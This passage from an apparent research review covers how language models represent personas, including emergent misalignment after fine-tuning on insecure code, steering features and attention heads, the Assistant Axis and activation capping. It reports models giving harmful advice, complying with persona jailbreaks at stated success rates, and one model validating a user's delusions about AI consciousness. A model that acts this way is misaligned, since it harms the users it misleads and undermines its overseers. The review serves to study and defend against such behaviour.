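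The persona selection model can accommodate these results because it predicts a distribution over characters rather than a single villain. A language model could combine a malicious character with a sarcastic one in proportions that depend on its training data. But this makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who can combine ten features at any strength could probably match a wide range of profiles after seeing them. A better test would measure the features first, use them to predict a new model's profile, and compare the prediction with the model's answers.

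*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models deliberately role-playing. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 play eight toxic characters while answering a questionnaire about moral values. The characters consistently gave low scores to care and fairness, even when they gave the highest possible scores to values such as loyalty and authority. None of the eight reproduced the fine-tuned models' answers. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning damages the Assistant persona without replacing it with a toxic one. Eight invented characters are a small sample of those a model could play, so the result rules out a few obvious candidates, but the fine-tuned models could still be playing a less familiar one. Whether they have a consistent character at all is a separate question, which depends on how well their beliefs and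 other traits fit together.

The search method may also have affected which features looked most important. Wang and colleagues considered only features whose activity had risen after fine-tuning. Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much each feature had contributed to particular bad answers. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

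δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g describes how the loss on the answer changes with the activation. The value is high when the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers averaged this value over the tokens of the prompt and subtracted the value for an acceptable answer to the same prompt.

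They applied the method to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The 100 highest-scoring features included more that could change the level of misalignment under steering than the 100 whose activity had risen most did. They then repeated the procedure with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the same feature scored highest and had the strongest steering effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

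Dupré la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature and did not call it a persona. It is most active on long, emotional arguments about politics, and the output words closest to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Answers steered with it are aggressive and use extreme rhetoric. Such language could come from a character, but it could also come from an angry columnist, a campaign leaflet or a heated forum thread. The feature's effect on both kinds of misbehaviour could come from the rhetoric alone.

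## The view that the direction controls style

A language model could have a separate control for each style of writing, such as angry rhetoric, sarcasm or storytelling. On this view, a trait direction is one of these controls, and the character that readers notice in steered text is an effect of the wording.

The best evidence for this view comes from Izawa and colleagues, who traced trait directions back to the part of the model that produces them. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they found three attention heads, which are small components within a layer. They named these "Style Modulation Heads" because they seemed to change a response's style with little effect on facts or on the model's ability to follow instructions.

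### How a head contributes to a trait direction

The attention step in each layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. While the model writes a reply, for example, one head might put most of its weight on the word "Evil" in the system prompt, which brings information from that word to the current position. A matrix then converts each head's output to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the results together:

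attention(h) = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … + o_H W_H

Here o_i is the output of head i, W_i is its matrix and H is the number of heads.

Because the total is a sum, it is possible to calculate how much each head adds to a trait direction. Izawa and colleagues took the difference in means for each head's output and for the attention output as a whole. If f stands for that subtraction of averages, the contribution score of head i is

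s_i = (f(o_i)W_i) · f(attention(h))

The score is high when a head's output changes with the trait in the same direction as the layer's total output. Suppose a layer has three heads, and the vectors f(o_i)W_i are (2, 1), (1.5, −1) and (−0.5, 0). They add up to (3, 0), so the scores are 6, 4.5 and −1.5. These add up to 9, the squared length of the total vector. The third head's negative score means that it works against the trait.

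### Tracing six traits to a few heads

The six traits were evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and "loser", a chronically helpless persona. To find the right layer, Izawa and colleagues extracted each trait's direction before and after every attention step and every MLP. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at the attention step of layer 20, and then changed little through the remaining layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp turn was at layer 14. Steering the attention output at these layers raised the trait scores substantially, whereas steering an MLP's output had very little effect.

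Within those layers, heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama had high contribution scores for all six traits. The same heads ranked highest when the researchers compared only the angles between vectors, so their high rank was not due to large outputs. Hallucination fits the pattern less well. In Qwen, it responded best to steering at layer 19, where the researchers used heads 8, 9 and 11 instead.

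Helplessness and malice have little in common as aims or beliefs. Their shared heads are easier to explain if those heads adjust something general about how a response sounds.

Izawa and colleagues then tested whether the traits depended on these heads. They gave Qwen the system prompts that ask for a trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero for every token, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply. Removing random heads caused no such fall, nor did removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, held up while the researchers removed heads from layers 20 and 15. The test involved more than the three heads in layer 20, but it supports the claim that these traits depend on a small part of the model that is not needed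 for general knowledge.

Steering the heads also worked well. The researchers compared five places to add a trait vector, including the three heads alone and the residual stream after a layer, which is the usual choice. They tested each place by amplifying and suppressing all six traits, for 12 conditions per model. For each condition, they averaged the best trait result available at each level of coherence from 80 out of 100 upwards. Steering only the heads did best in 11 of the 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of the 12 for Llama. When they amplified humour in Qwen, steering the heads scored 60.7 and the usual method scored 17.8. Steering the heads that work against the trait as well lowered the score to 41.1.

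### Sarcasm, narration and tone

The features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o also give the style view some support, since most of the ten that best produce misalignment have labels related to sarcasm, satire or narration. Wang and colleagues used a grading model with a category for satirical and absurd answers, which did not count as misaligned. But its instructions excluded harmful answers from that category "even if you think that the model is joking about it". If a user needs money quickly and the model suggests robbing a bank, the answer counts as misaligned whether it is sincere or a joke. Strengthening a feature that makes GPT-4o sarcastic could therefore raise the misalignment score without making the model malicious.

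However, a direction that controls sarcasm changes the content of advice as well as its wording, because a sarcastic adviser recommends the opposite of what a sensible person would do. The direction might do this by making the model imitate a genre in which bad advice is normal, without any representation of what the adviser believes. That explanation would be simpler than one involving a represented agent, but it would no longer be about tone alone.

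Researchers have used the same methods to find controls for ordinary styles. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) uses single directions to control attributes such as emotional tone and linguistic style. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and capital letters for emphasis were among the ten most effectively steered traits in both models tested. A direction found by contrasting responses can therefore control something as superficial as capital letters. But some styles are hard to steer, since rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effectively steered traits.

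Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for different kinds of control within one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They collected features that were active when the model answered as the Assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. They strengthened and weakened each feature, had another model describe the effect on the text, and checked and labelled the results by hand. These are the main groups, with the number of features in each at the middle of the three layers they studied:

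| Group | Number | Effect of strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 48 | Changes the register, for example to formal, childlike or gritty |
| Narrative | 35 | Makes the text more vivid and literary |
| Concept | 24 | Brings in a subject such as heavy machinery, animals or teaching |
| Assistant-inducing | 5 | Introduces the Assistant's habits, commentary or identity |

The tone features are the closest to a style control. At this layer, 94% of them also had a consistent effect on the Assistant, so they do not depend on the role the model is playing.

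Other results from the same study suggest that style and speaker are hard to separate. Danilov and colleagues found no feature that gave a speaker the Assistant's style without changing anything else. Weakening 11 of the 92 narrative features across the three layers made the prose plainer and also changed who seemed to be speaking. The Assistant began to comment on the story or role from outside, or the characters took on its mannerisms.

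### Caricature and incoherence under strong steering

Steered text often reads like a caricature. GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona feature sounded like a comic-book villain, and Lu and colleagues report theatrical speech when they steer models far from the default Assistant. In Izawa and colleagues' example for passion, a user asks for a social media post supporting a local bookstore. At a steering strength of 1.5, the post turned into capital letters and strings of exclamation marks, and the judge gave it 99.4 out of 100 for the trait. Stronger steering made the punctuation more extreme. If the direction represented a passionate person, one might instead expect stronger steering to produce someone who cared more about the bookstore and had better ideas for saving it.

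Stronger steering makes the text fall apart. In another example from Izawa and colleagues, Qwen explains how to recycle household items under a system prompt that asks for humour:

| Steering strength | Humour score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At a strength of 2.5, the answer was mostly the word "like". Its humour score was still above 50, which shows that much of a trait score can come from manner when almost no content is left.

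Larger models also become incoherent when steered. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 harmful requests and counted an answer as coherent if it scored above 50. Only 20% of answers passed at a strength of 3, and 1% at 5. Some failures were repeated markers or almost no text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that coherence across 50 behaviours averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

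Izawa and colleagues blame the residual stream. It carries everything the model has computed so far, including facts, places and times, so a vector added there may also amplify noise unrelated to the trait. The better results from steering attention heads fit this explanation. A comparison on Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fits it too. Uniform steering for honesty or compassion moved activations much further than two more selective methods did, and it made the output less coherent at high strengths.

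Pushing any internal variable far outside its normal range can damage the text, so incoherence may be weak evidence of what a direction represents. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards different types of question, which are neither characters nor tones of voice, and fluency still fell at high strengths. The caricature that appears before the text becomes incoherent is better evidence for the style view, but a representation of a malicious speaker could also produce a cartoon villain when a researcher amplifies it beyond its range in training.

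*What Can We Actually Steer?* found that steering did as well as prompting or better for personality traits and misalignment, but much worse for imitating public figures. To imitate a particular politician, a model needs to draw on what that person knows and has said. A single direction seems able to convey a general disposition but not a particular individual, which counts against the idea that it contains a whole represented agent. Similarly, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality descriptions in a prompt override steering, so the model must have some other source of information about the speaker.

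### Whether the heads control style or content

Of the six traits, the name "Style Modulation Heads" suits humour and passion better than evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The system prompts for humour call for jokes, puns and "a witty or comedic tone", and those for passion specify vivid metaphors, short punchy sentences and exclamation points. Those for evil set the goal of working against human wellbeing. The hallucination prompts instruct the model to invent facts, dates and statistics when it doesn't know the answer, but an invented date can appear in the same style of prose as a correct one. The sycophancy prompts instruct the model to change its stated opinions to match the user's.

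None of the experiments separates these changes in content from changes in style. The researchers did include several controls:

- Removing random heads tests whether any heads would do.
- A comparison with the model's activations on 1,000 ordinary questions tests whether the sharp turn at one layer happens with all text. In Llama it did not, and in Qwen there was a weaker version of it.
- Three people compared pairs of responses and agreed with the judge about 93% of the time on which showed more of a trait. In these pairs, both responses were coherent.

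Controlling for style would require different pairs of responses. For evil, one response could give harmful advice in plain, friendly language and the other good advice in the voice of a villain. Steering the heads should move the model towards the villain's voice if they control style, and towards harmful advice if they carry malice. The judge's instructions for evil cover harm and manipulation, so a high score ought to reflect content, but a sinister tone could also influence it. In their conference poster, Izawa and colleagues write that the heads create "persona/style information", which treats persona and style as the same thing.

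The MMLU scores don't fill this gap. They stay steady even when steering has made the prose incoherent, and a model could keep all its knowledge of chemistry while changing whether it helps a poisoner. The coherence score has a separate problem with hallucination, because the judge's instructions reserve a score of 100 for answers that contain "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". A model that makes up facts fluently may therefore lose points for coherence.

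Some results suggest that the six traits are not all of one kind. For Llama, steering the heads was the best method except when amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after the attention step worked better. For hallucination, steering the residual stream scored 56.3 and steering the heads scored 38.5. The traits also differed in their incoherent responses, where capital letters and missing line breaks were common for passion, humour and sycophancy but less so for evil, hallucination and "loser".

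Izawa and colleagues, who named the heads, reach a similar conclusion. When they amplified evil, sycophancy or hallucination, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. They infer that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts" and come from circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns side effects on other tests and not the harmful responses themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the same conclusion with other methods, finding that most of a set of persona directions lay outside a comparable set of style directions.

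### What the location of a trait can show

The argument from localisation is that a character, with beliefs and aims, should involve much of the model, whereas three heads are enough for a tone of voice. But the localisation found in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did not carry over to two larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output worked at six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the trait. Both models had some heads with large effects, but these were spread over several layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to distribute the same function more widely. The two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

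When a system prompt describes an evil assistant, only attention can bring that information to the reply, whether it concerns tone, a property of the speaker or a whole character. On any of these views, a trait is therefore likely to appear first in the output of some attention heads, so tracing it to even a very small number of heads would not settle what those heads represent.

When a model writes dialogue for the countess who has poisoned her nephew's wine, a few heads could carry the information that she is malicious from the start of the scene to each word of her reply. Later layers could use that information to produce both her silky "dear boy" and her urging him to drink. Removing those heads would remove both the tone and the murderous intent, but the model would still write coherent sentences and answer chemistry questions correctly. Izawa and colleagues would have seen the same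 results if the heads they studied carried this kind of speaker attribute.

Other studies have found heads that do something similar. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), one head behaved almost identically for three types of sycophantic persona, moving its attention towards the words describing the persona whenever one was present. This looks more like collecting information about the speaker than setting a particular tone. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared the 32 heads in Gemma-3 whose activity best revealed sycophancy with the 32 that revealed it least. The first group concentrated on the later part of the dialogue, and seemed to focus on disagreement and earlier sycophantic remarks. A head that responds to disagreement is using the content of the conversation, although it could still be using it to set a tone. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026)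 identifies heads that help a model fit its answers to an individual user's preferences, which suggests that heads can also specialise in information about someone other than the speaker.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) directly tested whether attention carries a persona forward. The experiment kept the text of a conversation with Qwen3-32B the same and changed only the activations stored for the assistant's earlier words, moving them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in layers 32 to 47. The model's next reply shifted, so the model had evidently taken some of its current persona from its stored activations and not only from the text. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

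The heads probably don't carry the whole persona. *As X, Do Y* (2026) removed a long description of a persona from a prompt and inserted, at the prompt's last token, the activation that the model had computed with the description present. If that activation contained the persona, the model should have continued as before. But inserting it reduced the typical difference from the original predictions over the next ten tokens only from 3.05 to 2.64, where 0 means identical. Inserting predicted activations at several layers did no better. To stay in character, the model had to keep referring back to the description through its attention heads.

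## The view that directions are coordinates for characters

On a third view, trait directions are coordinates for characters. One coordinate isn't enough to identify a character, just as latitude alone can't distinguish New York from Madrid, which both lie at about 40 degrees north. A model's position along the direction for malice gives one property of whichever character is speaking, and describing that character takes many such positions. Each direction would then be an attribute of the speaker that comes in degrees. This would also explain how a few attention heads could carry a trait through a conversation without carrying the whole persona.

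The best evidence for this view comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared hundreds of characters inside the same models instead of studying one trait at a time.

### Mapping 275 roles

The researchers computed role vectors in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, from 1,200 responses for each of the 275 roles. They asked questions that different characters might answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model separated responses in which the model fully took on the role from those in which it played along but still called itself an AI. The researchers averaged the two groups separately, so a role such as robot could have two vectors. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

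To find the main ways in which the role vectors differ, they used principal component analysis. This method subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one, then finds the direction along which the results are most spread out. In symbols, the first component is the direction u of length 1 that maximises

Σ (u · (r_j − r̄))²

where r_j is a role vector and r̄ is the average of them all. The second component is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

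Suppose each of four roles is represented by a vector of two numbers. After subtracting the average, the vectors are (3, 1) for consultant, (3, −1) for reviewer, (−3, 1) for ghost and (−3, −1) for bard. The squares of the first numbers add up to 36 and those of the second numbers to 4, so the first component holds 90% of the variation. A role's position on that component is enough to tell a consultant from a ghost, but not a ghost from a bard.

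In the real models, a few components also accounted for much of the variation. The table shows how many explain 70% of it, and some of the roles at each end of the first three components.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 70% | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| First component | Bohemian, bard / engineer, analyst | Wanderer, trickster / evaluator, consultant | Ghost, bard / tutor, consultant |
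| Second component | Chef, bartender / synthesizer, theorist | Swarm, hive / teenager, amateur | Swarm, hive / teenager, amateur |
| Third component | Archaeologist, composer / teacher, tutor | Caregiver, counselor / hacker, spy | Idealist, evangelist / robot, mathematician |

The first component is much the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each role aligned with it, and the correlation between every pair of models was above 0.92. The later components are less similar across models, and the third component in Gemma has almost nothing in common with the third in the other two.

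The researchers then looked for the default Assistant on this map. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from one end on the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine. They had computed the components from the roles alone, so nothing in the method forced the Assistant to one end. In these models, the main difference between characters seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

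The main differences found also depend on which characters researchers choose. Lu and colleagues developed their list with Claude Sonnet 4, and it includes many ghosts and consultants. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used personas that included refusing, being frustrated, belonging to a culture and writing with emoji. Its first component ran from refusal to frustration, which the researchers interpreted as how far the persona constrains behaviour, and its third captured style. The components are therefore better understood as convenient axes for a particular sample than as the dimensions a model uses to organise characters.

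The map also covers only part of the models' activity. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the responses.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Since the first component appeared to measure similarity to the Assistant, the researchers defined a direction that measures it more directly. The Assistant Axis is

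v = a − (1/N) Σ r_j

where a is the model's average activation when it answers the same questions as its default self, and the sum runs over the N role vectors from fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Lu and colleagues recommend using this formula because the first component doesn't always have the same meaning. In the older Llama 3.1 70B, the default Assistant did not lie at either end of it.

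This axis is another difference in means, so it includes everything that separates default answers from role-play, probably including a sober tone. To find out what else the axis affects, the researchers steered the models away from the Assistant. They assigned 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that models usually play while still describing themselves as an AI, and asked questions such as "Where did you come from?"

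In the role of an economist, Qwen said that Alibaba had developed it in China when it was not steered, and that it had been born in São Paulo when it was. As a debugger, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience, and as a secretary, it identified itself as Evelyn Carter. Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma took on nonhuman ones more often.

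The vector affects more than tone, since it led the model to give an economist a birthplace. But it can't contain the birthplace, because the same vector produced a different name and history for each role. The simplest explanation is that it changes one property, roughly whether the speaker is an AI assistant, and the model fills in the rest from the prompt. GPT-4o's assistant persona feature, which peaks just before the Assistant's turn, may track something similar.

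Stronger steering produced mystical or theatrical prose, especially in Gemma and Llama. Gemma, in the role of a judge, wrote "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Such prose could reflect a change of register or result from pushing activations beyond their normal range, as could other caricatures under strong steering.

Steering towards the Assistant changed the substance of answers too. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question with a jailbreak that assigned the model a persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a jailbreak, the same kinds of question led to harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. In one example, the prompt told Llama to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. The unsteered model recommended vandalism and cyberattacks,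 and the steered model recommended boycotts and reporting the businesses to regulators. In most cases, steered models redirected the request in this way instead of refusing it.

### Activation capping

Steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that are already close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its position on the axis is below a threshold τ:

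h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Here v has been rescaled to length 1. Despite the name, the cap works as a floor. Take v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), h = (1, 1, 1) and τ = 2. The projection h · v is 1.4, which is 0.6 below the threshold, so capping adds 0.6v:

h′ = (1, 1, 1) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.36, 1, 1.48)

The new projection is 2. If the original projection had been 2.5, the minimum in the formula would have been zero and h would not have changed.

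The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded while mapping the roles. They applied the cap at eight adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings after trying many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new jailbreaks.

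In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to be an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. With capping, which set a floor on the coordinate along one axis, Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused the requests. Capping therefore changed what the character would do without removing it. This is easier to explain if the axis represents one property of the broker than if it represents the whole character.

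### Why one coordinate does not identify a character

Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful behaviour. They began 2,750 conversations by giving a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful questions, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these figures shows that position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

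The roles of angel and demon show why the relationship is only moderate. They lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. This coordinate alone could show that the model was no longer playing the Assistant, but not whether it was playing an angel or a demon. Moving away from the Assistant therefore doesn't determine which traits the new character has, though Lu and colleagues conclude that it "opens up the possibility" of harmful ones.

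Closeness to the Assistant may not be a single property. Danilov and colleagues compared the Assistant with the four roles they gave to Gemma-3-4B. The English teacher was the most similar in tone and subject matter, sharing features for these with the Assistant about twice as often as chance would predict. But the features that produce the Assistant's habits and its identity as an AI were most active for the factory robot. A single number for distance from the Assistant combines these two kinds of similarity.

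More coordinates bring the description closer to a particular character. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted 385 trait directions and found that two components explained 59% of the variation among them, while 21 were needed to explain 90%. It then projected the dialogue of fictional heroes and villains onto the trait directions and compared the resulting profiles with people's ratings of the same characters. In the examples shown, the correlations across 195 pairs of traits ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. These examples were selected, and the paper also describes three failures, but the results suggest that a long list of coordinates can capture a fair amount of what readers notice about a character.

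A full profile of traits would still leave out much of what makes a represented agent. The countess who has poisoned her nephew's wine might be malicious, charming and patient, but another character could have all three traits to the same degree without having poisoned anyone. Her belief that the nephew suspects nothing matters in a few lines of one scene, so it would mostly disappear if researchers made a role vector for her by averaging over 1,200 answers to general questions. Averaging keeps what stays constant across a character's answers, which makes it well suited to finding dispositions but not particular beliefs and plans. Role vectors therefore look like bundles of traits partly because of how researchers make them.

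There is also some evidence of coordinates whose meaning depends on the active role, such as a preference direction that tracks what the current character wants. A fixed set of traits would not fully explain such coordinates.

### Persona drift and what persists between turns

A represented agent should carry its beliefs and aims from one situation to the next. Lu and colleagues tested how stable a model's position is over conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. The researchers call this persona drift. In one case, Qwen told a user who was becoming deluded about AI consciousness, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages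 with capping, Qwen responded cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

The word "drift" suggests a gradual movement in which each reply starts from where the last one ended. To test this, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and used them to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

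If each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it had been, messages would predict the change better than the position. The results are the other way round. They fit a model that works out its position afresh on every turn, mainly from what the user has just written. Such a model would also produce a low figure for the change, because the change depends on the previous message as well as the latest one. Let R² be the share of variation in position that the latest message explains, and let ρ be the correlation between the effects of successive messages. If everything else is random from turn to turn, the share of variation in the change that the latest message explains is

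R²(1 − ρ)² / (2[R²(1 − ρ) + 1 − R²])

Conversations tend to stay on one subject, so ρ could easily be 0.5. With the R² values that Lu and colleagues found, the formula then gives between 0.09 and 0.16, a range that includes the 0.10 they measured. Their result therefore doesn't require any memory of the model's earlier position.

It doesn't rule out such a memory either. As Lu and colleagues point out, the simulated users had read the model's earlier replies, so their messages depended on those replies. If a model starts to sound mystical, the user may reply in kind, and that message will then predict another mystical reply.

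In the experiment with angels and demons, the model answered the same harmful questions differently depending on the role it had played one turn earlier. What carried over may have been only the role instruction, which was still in the conversation. That explanation does not apply to the experiment in *Where is the Mind?* that edited Qwen's stored activations, because the text stayed the same. When asked "who are you?", Qwen called itself a ghost in the machine all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. A judge also scored its answers to 12 other questions from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the self-described conscious being), and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 after the edit.

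Without such an edit, the stored activations follow from the text, and a model can rebuild them by rereading the transcript. Drift can also persist after part of the transcript is lost. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 occasions in long coding sessions when software had compacted the conversation, replacing earlier material with a shorter version. A judge model's drift scores changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no change. The text that remained must have been enough to maintain the drift.

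Models may also differ in how quickly they change. Danilov and colleagues found features that activate when Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are immersed in a role or story, and tracked them over ten-turn conversations with an emotional simulated user. Gemma's feature was strongly active from the first reply, while Llama's was inactive at first and rose to the level seen in role-play by the fourth turn, even though the first message was emotional. The gradual rise suggests that Llama's state depends on more than the latest message, unless the user's later messages were more intense. The study used only 12 emotional openings, and its features are not the Assistant Axis, though the researchers think the two are related.

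The axis may not always describe the model's own character. In another experiment from *Where is the Mind?*, the researchers capped Qwen only while it was writing, which kept its replies close to the Assistant. Its activations on the user's words were nearly the same as in a conversation without capping. The researchers suggest that the axis describes the user during the user's turn. Similarly, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), Olmo-3-7B processed 1,652 pieces of advice written by people. When the advice was gloomy and fatalistic, its activations projected towards roles such as narcissist and provocateur, although Olmo was not playing a character. Such a coordinate seems to apply to whoever produced the text, so the model would need something else to track which character is its own.

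None of this rules out a persisting agent. The countess might be cold to a servant and, a moment later, warm to the nephew she is still planning to kill. Her position on a warmth axis would change with the person she was talking to, while her plan stayed the same. Lu and colleagues tracked one coordinate, so they would have missed a stable set of aims elsewhere in the activations.

### Regions on the map

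The coordinate view can be compatible with characters if certain combinations of coordinates are special. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that a persona is a region of the coordinate space rather than a point, because a model's position fluctuates from token to token even when its behaviour stays recognisable. A region would count as a persona if models tended to enter it, were hard to move out of it, and behaved consistently in many situations while inside it.

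The region around the Assistant is the strongest candidate. In the conversation with the information broker, Qwen began far from the Assistant, but practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back. In half of the researchers' repeated runs, it then refused to help the user get a fake passport, after consistently complying with earlier harmful requests. The paper's second candidate is the malicious persona in emergent misalignment, because training on quite different kinds of bad data shifts models in similar directions.

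The evidence that models resist leaving these regions is less clear. Since the latest message predicts position so well, a model may stay near the Assistant only because users keep asking questions that an assistant would answer. Like a point, a region defined by ranges of traits describes what sort of character is speaking but not what that character knows or plans.

### Whether a single straight axis is enough

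All these measurements assume that a property of the speaker corresponds to a straight line through the model's activations. Lu and colleagues call this assumption "likely flawed" for the Assistant, because models may represent some information nonlinearly.

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) found signs that about 2,000 personas in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters lie near a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. A straight line between two points on a curved surface can leave the surface, just as a straight line from New York to Madrid passes underground. An activation halfway between two personas may therefore not correspond to any persona.

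The researchers tested whether distances on the surface matched behaviour. For each persona, they chose a second persona that behaved similarly and a third whose behaviour differed at least three times as much, then checked which was closer. The more similar persona was closer in 61% to 62% of comparisons by straight-line distance and in 66% to 68% by distance along the surface, where guessing would give 50%. Curvature seems to matter, but even distance along the surface was wrong in about a third of these fairly easy comparisons. Much of a persona's behaviour must depend on something other than its position on the surface.

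The axis also changes with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation can't account for most of the gap. In every language except English, the default Assistant fell below the capping threshold Lu and colleagues set in English. Applying the cap in Swahili would therefore adjust the ordinary Assistant as though it had drifted.

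Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single representation of the Assistant across languages, but the axis is the difference between the Assistant and the average role, so a change in either would alter it. Qwen fully took on its roles in only 38% of responses in the languages with the least online text, compared with 82% in those with the most, and no human checked the machine-translated prompts. The English axis also worked almost as well for steering. When the researchers steered away from the Assistant during jailbreaks, the model gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with each language's own axis than with the English one. The axes seem to share a component that affects behaviour, along with parts specific to each language.

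Lu and colleagues add that some aspects of the Assistant may be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, without appearing explicitly in its activations. *Where is the Mind?* suggests that a position on the map could select among patterns of behaviour that the weights already contain. The activations would then need to carry only a small amount of information about the current character, enough to select it but not to describe it fully. Researchers who looked only at the activations would find the coordinates but miss how the weights use them.

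## The view that no character is needed

Training changes a model's weights, and the same weight can affect answers on many subjects. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could therefore change its answers about money or marriage as a side effect. Several groups of researchers have proposed explanations of emergent misalignment that do not require a malicious character inside the model. The proposed causes are overlapping weights, sensitivity to prompts, similarity to the training data, the ease of learning a general rule, and damage to the model's ability to play characters.

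### Accumulation and inference

Nadaf contrasts two kinds of explanation for why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. On the *inference* account, of which the persona selection model is one version, bad training data changes the model's estimate of who is writing. The model uses that estimate on every subject, so training on bad code also affects its advice about money. On the *accumulation* account, training strengthens whatever helps with the narrow task. Some of what it strengthens also governs unrelated behaviour, so broad misalignment arises as a side effect.

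Let g_code be the gradient that shows how to change each weight to make a piece of insecure code more probable, and let g_harm be the same for a harmful answer to an unrelated question. A small training step of size η along g_code changes the log-probability of the harmful answer by about

Δ ≈ η (g_code · g_harm)

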